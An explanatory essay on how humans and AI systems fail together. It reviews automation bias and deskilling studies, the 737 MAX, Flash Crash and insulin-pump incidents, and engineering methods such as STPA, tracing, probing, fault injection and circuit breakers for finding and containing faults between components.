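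A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

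The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An employee reviewing refunds may similarly be tempted to approve them if refusing one requires a written explanation and approving one takes a single click.

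Training offers uncertain protection against bad AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 3.9% among US Military Academy cadets and 9.0% among the general public. However, the cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, and they may have differed in many ways besides training.

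People do catch machine errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually identified them, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. One invented detail was a heart feature that the scan report did not mention. A doctor can check that by reading the report, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suspicion rating has to judge the image again. Sánchez suggests that AI help works best where checking is easy, but no study in the review tested this directly.

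In one experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert, so replacing the AI with a human adviser would not necessarily have helped.

### When a pair beats its better half

A company deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs to know how the person and the machine perform together and how each performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured all three. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons.

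Hedges' *g* puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair usually beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI:

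| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People could have reached 69% on the hotel reviews by accepting the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases and using their own in the rest, since 0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% is about 69%, so they showed little sign of knowing when the AI was wrong. On the birds, the pair scored above 81%, the most that random mixing could give, so people must have been choosing well between the two answers. If their mistakes and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time, and the pair came close to that limit.

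Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human oversight works best when the person is better at the task than the machine, and becomes less reliable as the machine improves. Bainbridge had already noted the difficulty of asking operators to check a computer that made better decisions than they did.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. Their results were slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to draw a conclusion. Results were also better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than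 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options.

The experiments predate most current language models, and many used tasks and participants unlike those in a workplace. But a later trial that Sánchez reviews fits the pattern. In it, 50 doctors worked on written cases. The median score was 74% for doctors without the language model GPT-4 and 76% for doctors with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These results measure only accuracy, and a company may still want a person to approve a decision because someone must be accountable for it, or because a rare error would be very damaging.

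### How people take on a machine's bias

A wrong suggestion can affect later decisions as well as the one it was meant for. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people judged 53% of all the groups to be more sad.

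The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups sad. A program trained to match noisy answers can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test, they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad". The faces did not help predict these labels, and the program answered "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the program reproduced the bias without increasing it.

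New participants first judged a group of faces themselves, then saw the program's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the program disagreed, compared with 11% when the other answer came from a person. Their first answers, given before they saw the program's, also drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers varied both the source of the advice and what they told participants about it:

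| Actual source | What participants believed | "Sad" answers at the start | "Sad" answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Person | Person | No clear change | No clear change |

So both the program's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI contributed. People picked up accuracy as well as bias, in much the same way. When other participants estimated the direction of moving dots alongside an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people about as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less.

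In another experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants then chose white men more often when asked which person in a set of photographs was most likely to be a financial manager. People who looked at abstract patterns instead did not show this change.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment they followed it for only one pass, from one group of people to a program and then to a second group, without retraining the program on the second group's answers. A company could complete the loop by training the next version of its employees' AI assistant on their decisions. The bias might then keep growing, or it might level off if the employees can check their answers against the facts. In the experiment, people working alone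 lost most of their initial bias within a few rounds.

### Skill after months of AI help

The best recent test of Bainbridge's claim that skills fade comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with the software, but those trials did not measure how well the doctors detect them when they later work without it.

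*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how often doctors at four Polish clinics found adenomas without AI before and after the clinics began using it in late 2021. After that, the clinics used AI for some patients and not others, depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

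Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when working without AI. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results with AI switched on make it harder to separate lost skill from these changes. With AI, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. If the software worked as well as it had in the trials, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the busier doctors searched less carefully. Loss of skill could still explain part of the fall, particularly if the doctors had become worse at searching even with the software on.

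By contrast, the newer *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain or loss of skill among either experienced or inexperienced doctors, after adjusting for differences between patients. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Before adjustment, the share among experienced doctors was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

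For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. Pedersen and colleagues note that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Attention might drop while people expect help and recover once the help is gone.

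That cannot be the whole explanation, because Japanese doctors who alternated between rooms with and without AI did not get worse at detecting adenomas without it either. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 examinations at one hospital over three years and found that doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. However, ordinary experience gained over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill, and the hospital did not assign doctors at random.

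Sánchez's October 2026 review is incomplete because it includes direct evidence on the question only from the Polish study. Together, the three studies suggest that loss of skill is possible but not inevitable over months or a few years. They cannot show whether Bainbridge's worry about later generations is justified, because the experienced doctors had learned the work without AI. The customer-support workers who kept their faster pace during outages had also used their assistant for only a few months.

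### One sensor and two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

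The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing can lose lift, and MCAS was supposed to lower the nose before that happened. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that Lion Air's replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high. In response to the high reading, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose, for up to nine seconds at a time. If the pilot corrected this with a switch on the control column, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later because the reading was still too high.

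The pilots could have stopped the failure with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. Another crew had used those switches on the same aircraft the night before, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, and landed safely. But that crew did not report everything that had happened, so the mechanics and the next crew had an incomplete description of the fault.

The next captain corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Neither pilot knew of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. The checklist that would have led them to the switches described a continuous movement, but this movement stopped and restarted. Meanwhile, the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

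Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would begin the right response within a few seconds. According to a 2020 investigation by a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement without the alarms that a failed sensor would cause. The tests therefore left out much of what made the problem hard to recognise.

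By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about the two switches that cut power to the tail motor. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US board agreed that MCAS played a central part but argued that the crew could have recovered by reducing engine power and correcting the tail more fully before switching off the motor.

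Engineers had been much better placed than the pilots to stop the failure because they had years rather than seconds to consider it. Since 2020, US rules have required MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep. A similar comparison before the crashes would have kept MCAS from moving the tail in response to one bad reading.

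### Traders who withdrew together

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points down on the day. The main official account, published that September by staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, begins with an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts track the S&P 500 share index, so other traders' programs quickly pass changes in their price on to shares.

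The fund used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded about 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Total trading in those seconds was therefore about 55,000 contracts, which would add about 5,000 to the program's sales target. The activity made it look as though buyers could absorb thousands more contracts when there were hardly any new buyers.

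The futures exchange's safety system then halted trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover, but trouble continued in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved so far, leaving people to decide whether to restart them. Some firms withdrew from the market, while others traded less or offered much worse prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent a share.

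The fund's staff could have stopped the spread at the start by setting a minimum price or a longer period for the sale. Later, a trader at any one firm could have kept buying, but had good reasons not to. The prices might have been a data error, the exchange might cancel only some trades, and the firm could lose a lot of money while finding out. Withdrawing was sensible for one firm but harmful when many did it together, as with robotaxis stopping at dark traffic lights.

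Regulators responded with halts that give people time to decide. From June 2010, trading in certain shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. A system introduced from 2013 blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The whole US market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. It closes for the day if the fall reaches 20%.

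The evidence on trading halts is mixed. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Because a fund's price depends on the shares it holds, a halt in one could make the other harder to price. In March 2020, the whole US market halted four times, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, although there was no similar market without halts for comparison. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they twice ended trading early. Some investors may have rushed to sell before the next halt. A halt loosens the coupling between traders, but it helps only if they return with better information.

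### The phone app and the insulin pump

In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app that communicates with its insulin pump. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice, the app could crash, and the phone's operating system would then restart it automatically. Repeated crashes and restarts made the app exchange so much data with the pump over Bluetooth that the pump's battery drained. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected and stop delivering insulin.

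The restart was meant to help the system recover, but it kept the failure going, just as retries keep an overloaded server busy. The pump can deliver insulin without the phone, but nothing protected its battery from a faulty app, so the restart also let a fault in an optional app disable an essential device. A limit on how often the app could connect would have contained the failure.

By mid-April 2024, the company had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. The recall covered about 86,000 users' devices in the United States. A report does not prove that the app caused the injury, and people do not report every injury, so the number of injuries the app caused could be lower or higher.

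The user could have stopped the failure from spreading by charging the pump, closing the app or switching to another source of insulin. The pump warns of a low battery, but a warning is less useful to someone who is asleep or far from a charger. Few people would suspect a phone app of causing a pump to fail. Until the recall, someone who had relied on the battery lasting for days had little reason to check it more often.

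### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has argued that blame for such failures tends to fall on the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. She argues that people still held the operator responsible even though automation had taken over much of the control.

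The 737 MAX crashes partly support her. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive said that pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures in some cases. But official investigators attributed much of the responsibility to the plane's design and its approval, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with the regulator over training, and a jury acquitted him. Blame shifted away from the pilots of the crashed planes, perhaps because two similar crashes within five months made pilot error a less convincing explanation.

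Elish's argument fits the Flash Crash less well. The traders who withdrew were closest to the failure, but they had generally broken no rules, and regulators changed the rules instead. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. He was an individual in a very large system, as Elish would expect, but he had deliberately misled other traders and had no duty to supervise their programs.

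In the insulin-pump case, the official notice attributed the fault to the software and did not blame the users. But users still had to install the corrected app, watch the battery and carry backup supplies in case the pump stopped.

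## How to find and contain faults that lie between components

The insulin pump's phone app was defective, but it became dangerous only because the phone kept restarting it and the pump kept responding. Someone who inspected only the phone or only the pump would have found it working as designed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that losses from interactions between components that all work as intended are growing in number and importance. When software contributes to a loss, it has usually done what its developers intended, but that behavior was unsafe in the larger system.

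### What an inspection of the parts leaves out

Some faults lie in the timing between components. A large Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in October 2025 began in DynamoDB, the company's database service. One program in DynamoDB produces lists of working servers, and several copies of a second program, the Enactor, publish them. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* follows the company's account of what went wrong. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the published one, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another Enactor published a much newer list. The slow Enactor did not check again, so it overwrote the new list with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted the old list because it was out of date. That left the service's address record empty, so customers' programs could not find the database, a failure that testing one Enactor by itself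 could not have produced.

An assumption can be just as hard to see. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, probably crashed because its software mistook the vibration of its unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the legs were meant to report touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, the software's requirements did not mention these signals. Engineers had also set the software to start early to even out the load on the processor.

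Inspecting two components may not reveal that they depend on the same supplier. A customer could not have learned from Claude's or Grok's answers that both models ran partly on computers in Memphis.

Google advises engineers to test components together as well as separately. That helps, but the retailer in the refund example cannot easily run a joint test with three other companies, and even a joint test may never produce the order of events that causes the failure. Five other methods can find some of the faults that such tests miss.

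### Hazard analysis of control loops

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control. It divides a system into control loops. In each loop, a controller (a program or a person) issues commands and receives feedback. The controller acts on its own model of the situation, which may be wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws such a loop for a lander crash. The computer received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air, its model then showed the craft on the ground, and it disabled the thruster.

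The method's manual, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, sets out four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask when each command would be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
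4. Ask how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may misbehave or have bad feedback, or its command may get lost or have the wrong effect.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) illustrates the steps with a real outage. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. A cut below what the service needs is an unsafe command. Engineers had worked hard on how the program calculated new quotas but understood less about the usage figures it received. In 2021 those figures were far too low for a critical service, so the program scheduled a large cut. A safety rule delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but no one was notified that it was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

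By March 2026, a Google engineer had used STPA and a related method on dozens of the company's internal systems, according to Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) in *STPA for Software Workshop*. Each analysis of a complex system took weeks of engineers' time, and together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could fix in advance. These results are promising, but the number of scenarios does not show how many would have caused an outage.

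Two small studies compare STPA with older methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part and asks how each could fail. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply all three methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings:

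| Method | Share of all the safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The shares of requirements add up to 100% because they are percentages of what the students reported, so they do not show how many requirements all three methods missed. Each session had a two-hour limit, so some STPA groups may have run out of time.

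In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues used both methods to analyse a car's automatic braking system. STPA found 22 hazards, including 11 that FMEA missed, and FMEA found 21, including eight that STPA missed. Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of those that only FMEA found did. A different researcher carried out each analysis, which may explain part of the difference. The overlap was small enough that a careful company might want to use both.

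STPA does not rank hazards by likelihood or severity, and an analyst cannot ask about a dependency missing from the diagram. If the retailer draws each model provider as a single box, it will not discover the data centre they share, though a supply-chain map might show it. STPA also looks more effective when it is applied after a failure. Entropic Thoughts applied it to AWS's public summary and soon asked what happens if an Enactor deletes the list in use. The author estimates that the analysis would take about two hours, but already knew which programs to include.

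### Traces that follow one request

A trace is a linked record of the messages and actions involved in handling one request. The first component gives the request an ID number, and each later component passes it on. Every component records when it started, what it received, what it sent and whether it reported an error. Software then links the records with the same number. For a refund request, an engineer could see that the database took 40 milliseconds, the model six seconds and the employee nine minutes.

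Traces can reveal mistakes that don't show in the final result. In one part of their experiment on faulty messages between agents, Zhou and colleagues gave a team a second path for evidence. The team completed every task, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted bad evidence.

Working back from a symptom to its cause is harder. When the researchers added a fixed delay to the network, the agents experienced it as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in the rest. Lost data and broken connections also led to timeouts. Although the researchers had designed the experiment for tracing, only about 69% of the runs in which a fault took effect had all the records needed to determine whether an agent had noticed it.

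Storing a full trace of every request is expensive, so many companies keep only a sample. The identifying number also tends not to follow a request outside the company, so the retailer knows when it sent its question to the model provider and when the answer came back, but not which data centre handled it.

A trace that records only "success" or "error" will also miss wrong content. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy, and a tribunal held the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* points out that no component had compared the answer with the policy. The paper found that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent, meaning that no monitor flagged them. The sample is small and partly drawn from court documents, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Many of these failures could in principle have been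 detected, but nobody had installed the necessary check.

### Probing a service from outside

An outsider without access to anyone's records can still detect an unannounced update to a service, or a difference between two services that are supposed to be interchangeable. They can send a service the same requests at regular intervals, compare the replies with known answers or with another host's replies, and investigate any change.

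In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied companies that host models whose weights anyone can download. In late 2025, 23 of the 29 hosts in their sample offered the same DeepSeek model. Hosts tended to list similar prices for a given model but differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. They sometimes reported a failure with the wrong status code or an empty error message, so a program written for one host could mistake another host's failure for a success. In one comparison, choosing among hosts raised a model's average speed by about 90% over its developer's own service. The researchers work on AI Ping, which routes requests among hosts, and they kept the underlying logs private.

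Li and colleagues did not test whether the hosts were running identical weights. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin that they cite, describes a way to check. It compares many replies from a host with many from the published model to test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Eleven of 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models failed the test. A version might fail because, for example, the host compressed the model to save money. Failing does not show that the host's answers are worse.

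Probes easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault strikes a fraction *f* of requests at random, the chance that *n* probes include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Ten probes have a 65% chance of encountering a fault that affects one request in ten, but only a 10% chance if it affects one in a hundred. Reaching a 95% chance of encountering the rarer fault would take 299 probes. A provider that recognises the probes could also treat them differently from other requests.

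### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch what happens. They first record how the system normally behaves. Then they choose a fault and where to introduce it, limit how many requests it can affect, and compare the results with an otherwise identical run without the fault. Some companies do this in live services, a practice known as chaos engineering, and need a way to stop the test at once.

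Injecting faults lets engineers observe how the system responds instead of predicting it. The results can depend heavily on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' teams with a second path, corrupted messages made 99.6% of shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Messages with missing parts affected repairs more, causing 100% of them to fail compared with 53.0% of shopping tasks. The retailer therefore cannot rely on another company's tests of a different job.

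In the same experiment, a larger share of failures were silent with redundancy: 51.6% in the team with the second path, compared with 18.6% in a simple chain of agents. The second path had prevented most of the obvious failures, so the remaining ones were harder to notice.

The number of possible tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Zhou and colleagues sort the message faults that an agent can encounter into seven families. Testing one fault from each family at each of the refund system's six components takes 42 tests, and testing every pair of these faults in different components takes another 735. The accidents Perrow described involved such combinations. Testers also won't inject a fault that none of them has imagined, and a live test may harm customers.

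### Reconstruction after an incident

After a failure, investigators gather the surviving records, put the events in order and ask why each safeguard failed to stop them. Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), uses the same control loops as STPA. For each controller, investigators ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its action seemed right at the time. Google uses CAST for its postmortems.

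Reconstructing a failure can uncover combinations that nobody thought to test, but it comes too late for the first victims and depends on records that several companies may hold. Choosing a "root cause" is also partly subjective. Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that investigators could trace an outage to the crash, the bug behind it, or the earlier decision to automate the task. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. After the AWS outage, at least one person thought the timing fault was so obvious that somebody should have caught it, which Entropic Thoughts describes as classic hindsight bias.

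It is hard to measure how accurate reconstructions are because independent records of the true cause are rare. Engineers can still test an explanation by injecting the suspected fault into a copy of the system. If the same failure does not follow, the explanation is probably incomplete.

### A refund that the retailer pays twice

Suppose the retailer moves its refund history to a new database table. The old query still runs, but the field for earlier refunds now comes back blank. A customer who has already received her refund asks for it again. The database returns her order and reports success. The model treats the blank as "no earlier refund" and proposes one. The employee sees the same blank and approves the refund. The payment goes through, so the retailer has refunded her twice even though every component reported success.

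If the retailer handles 1,000 refund requests a day and 2% come from people who have already received a refund, it makes 20 wrong payments a day. How many it makes in total depends on which method catches the error:

| Method | How it could catch the error | When |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | An analyst asks how the app could repeat a refund and notices that a blank field can mean two things | Before launch, or before Monday if engineers analyse the change |
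| Fault injection | A tester blanks the field for an order with an earlier refund, and the second refund goes through | Before launch, as a weakness in the design |
| Traces | A rule compares each refund with earlier payments for the same order | Within minutes |
| Outside probing | A test account with an earlier refund asks for another every hour | Within an hour, after about one wrong payment |
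| Reconstruction | Accountants notice the extra payments and investigators trace them back | At the end of the month, after about 600 wrong payments |

All the ways to catch the fault early require some foresight. A probe that uses an order with no earlier refund will pass, and so will any probe of the model alone, because the model behaves as it did the week before. Without the rule, traces would help very little, because if the retailer kept 1% of them, it would store one bad request every five days, labelled as a success. A claim checker like the one Xie and colleagues tested between agents would also approve the refund if it relied on the same incomplete record.

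The methods work better together. STPA can suggest the scenario, injection can confirm that nothing stops it, and the test order can then become the hourly probe. The repair is simple. The database should return "unknown" when it has no refund history, and the app should pass those cases to someone who can look up the payments.

### Limiting the damage

Some faults will get through anyway, and containment determines how much harm they do. The simplest containment measure is a request limit, which caps how much work a component accepts. When bursts of requests overwhelmed some of Microsoft's vision and reasoning models, engineers capped the queue, restricted some expensive settings and slowed requests from individual customers. Ranganathan and colleagues report that availability stabilised and that refusals and timeouts became less frequent, though the engineers made several changes at once.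 Limits also turn customers away, and in five of the 156 serious incidents in the study, the main error was a refusal for too many requests. The code that enforces a limit must also be sound, as Cloudflare's crash over an oversized file showed.

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a dependency after repeated failures. It rejects new calls immediately for a set time, then lets one through as a trial and resumes normal service if that succeeds. Suppose the retailer's app sends the model provider 20 requests a second and waits up to 30 seconds for each. If the provider stops answering, 600 requests will be waiting within 30 seconds. Once the breaker starts rejecting calls, it might let through one request every 30 seconds instead of 600, which gives the provider a chance to recover. The app also needs a shorter time limit, or it will take 30 seconds to notice the first failure.

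The evidence for circuit breakers here is indirect. Operators ended many of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues collected by shedding load, which a breaker does automatically. An overly sensitive breaker will cut off a healthy service after a brief disturbance. If many customers' breakers send traffic to the same second provider, they may overload it. Because a breaker counts errors, it would never open for the double refund.

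Compartments keep one customer's problems from affecting the others. Microsoft reports fewer refusals and a smaller impact from badly distributed traffic after separating its important customers. However, separate compartments need more spare capacity than a shared pool. If ten customers each send an average of 100 requests a second, at random moments, covering all but the rarest peaks (three standard deviations above the average) takes room for 130 requests a second in each compartment, or 1,300 in total. A shared pool needs room for about 1,095. Separation also fails if one tool can change every compartment, as happened with OpenAI's hundreds of clusters in December 2024.

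Gradual release limits the reach of a bad update. Engineers give the change to a few machines or customers, check for trouble, and then extend it to more. Microsoft had fewer server errors during deployments after it standardised certain model settings and checked them on an inner group first. The pause between stages has to be longer than the time a fault takes to show, and the first group has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the first group sends 10,000 requests a day, there is a 37% chance that a day will pass without a case. Waiting leaves systems exposed when the update closes a security hole, and it achieves nothing if nobody checks for trouble, as with Google's quota cut.

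Fallbacks need rehearsal because they can stop working without anyone noticing. A password may expire, or the second provider may change how it reports errors. The retailer could reveal both problems by sending 1% of its requests to the fallback all the time. It could also send all its requests there for an hour each month to test whether the fallback can carry the full load. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a case in which moving traffic to another region or endpoint improved service and shortened the incident, but engineers resolved only 7 of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic. A full rehearsal would probably have exposed OpenAI's reliance on its cloud provider's staff before the outage of 26 December 2024. Rehearsals cost money, may give some customers worse answers and can cause an outage. Having employees handle refunds without the model during the monthly rehearsal would also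 keep them in practice, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

### The monitor as another component

The main objection to these measures is that monitoring adds components and dependencies. Perrow made a similar point about safety devices. OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024, for example, began with a new monitoring tool. The AWS clean-up routine, which kept old lists from accumulating, deleted a list that was still in use. In July 2026, automatic defences at one of OpenAI's suppliers discarded legitimate traffic. Traces also create a security risk because they can put customers' messages from many components in one place.

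The analysis itself can also develop faults between its components. STPA takes a lot of work, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools of this kind and identifies hazards including unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to manipulate the results.

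Engineers can choose how tightly to couple a monitor to the system it checks. If every refund has to pass through a checking program that is up 99.9% of the time, the program adds about 9 hours of downtime a year. If the program only receives copies of the messages, refunds continue when it fails, but they go unchecked for those 9 hours. A retailer might hold large refunds while the program is down and let small ones through.

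Having a monitor work from copies is not enough to make it safe. OpenAI's monitoring tool did not handle customers' requests, but the load it created caused an outage. A monitor therefore also needs a cap on that load, a gradual release like any other change and, where possible, separate equipment. Running without a monitor is also risky. Google had several weeks to stop its quota cut, and a simple notification could have prevented the outage.

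Someone still has to check that the monitor works. The retailer can plant a known error, such as a repeat request on a test order that already has a refund, and see whether the alarm goes off. It can do this in its own app and database at any time, but it would need permission to do it inside the login service or the model provider's systems.

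## Rules for systems with many owners

The retailer in the refund example needs permission before it can test its login service or its model provider. A law could give someone the right to question those companies, require them to report failures, or make them pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers were asking whether such laws could work for AI well before the outages of the past two years.

### Why Scherer expected AI to be hard to regulate

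Regulators could easily find the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century because a nuclear plant or a chemical works needs an expensive site and people to run it. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that AI development differs in four ways. People can do it out of sight, on an ordinary computer. Those working on a single component may live in different countries. Separate components may come from people who never coordinated and didn't know how others would use their work. Outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works, partly because companies keep their code secret. Makers and mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts interact, but Scherer doubted that the same would be true of AI.

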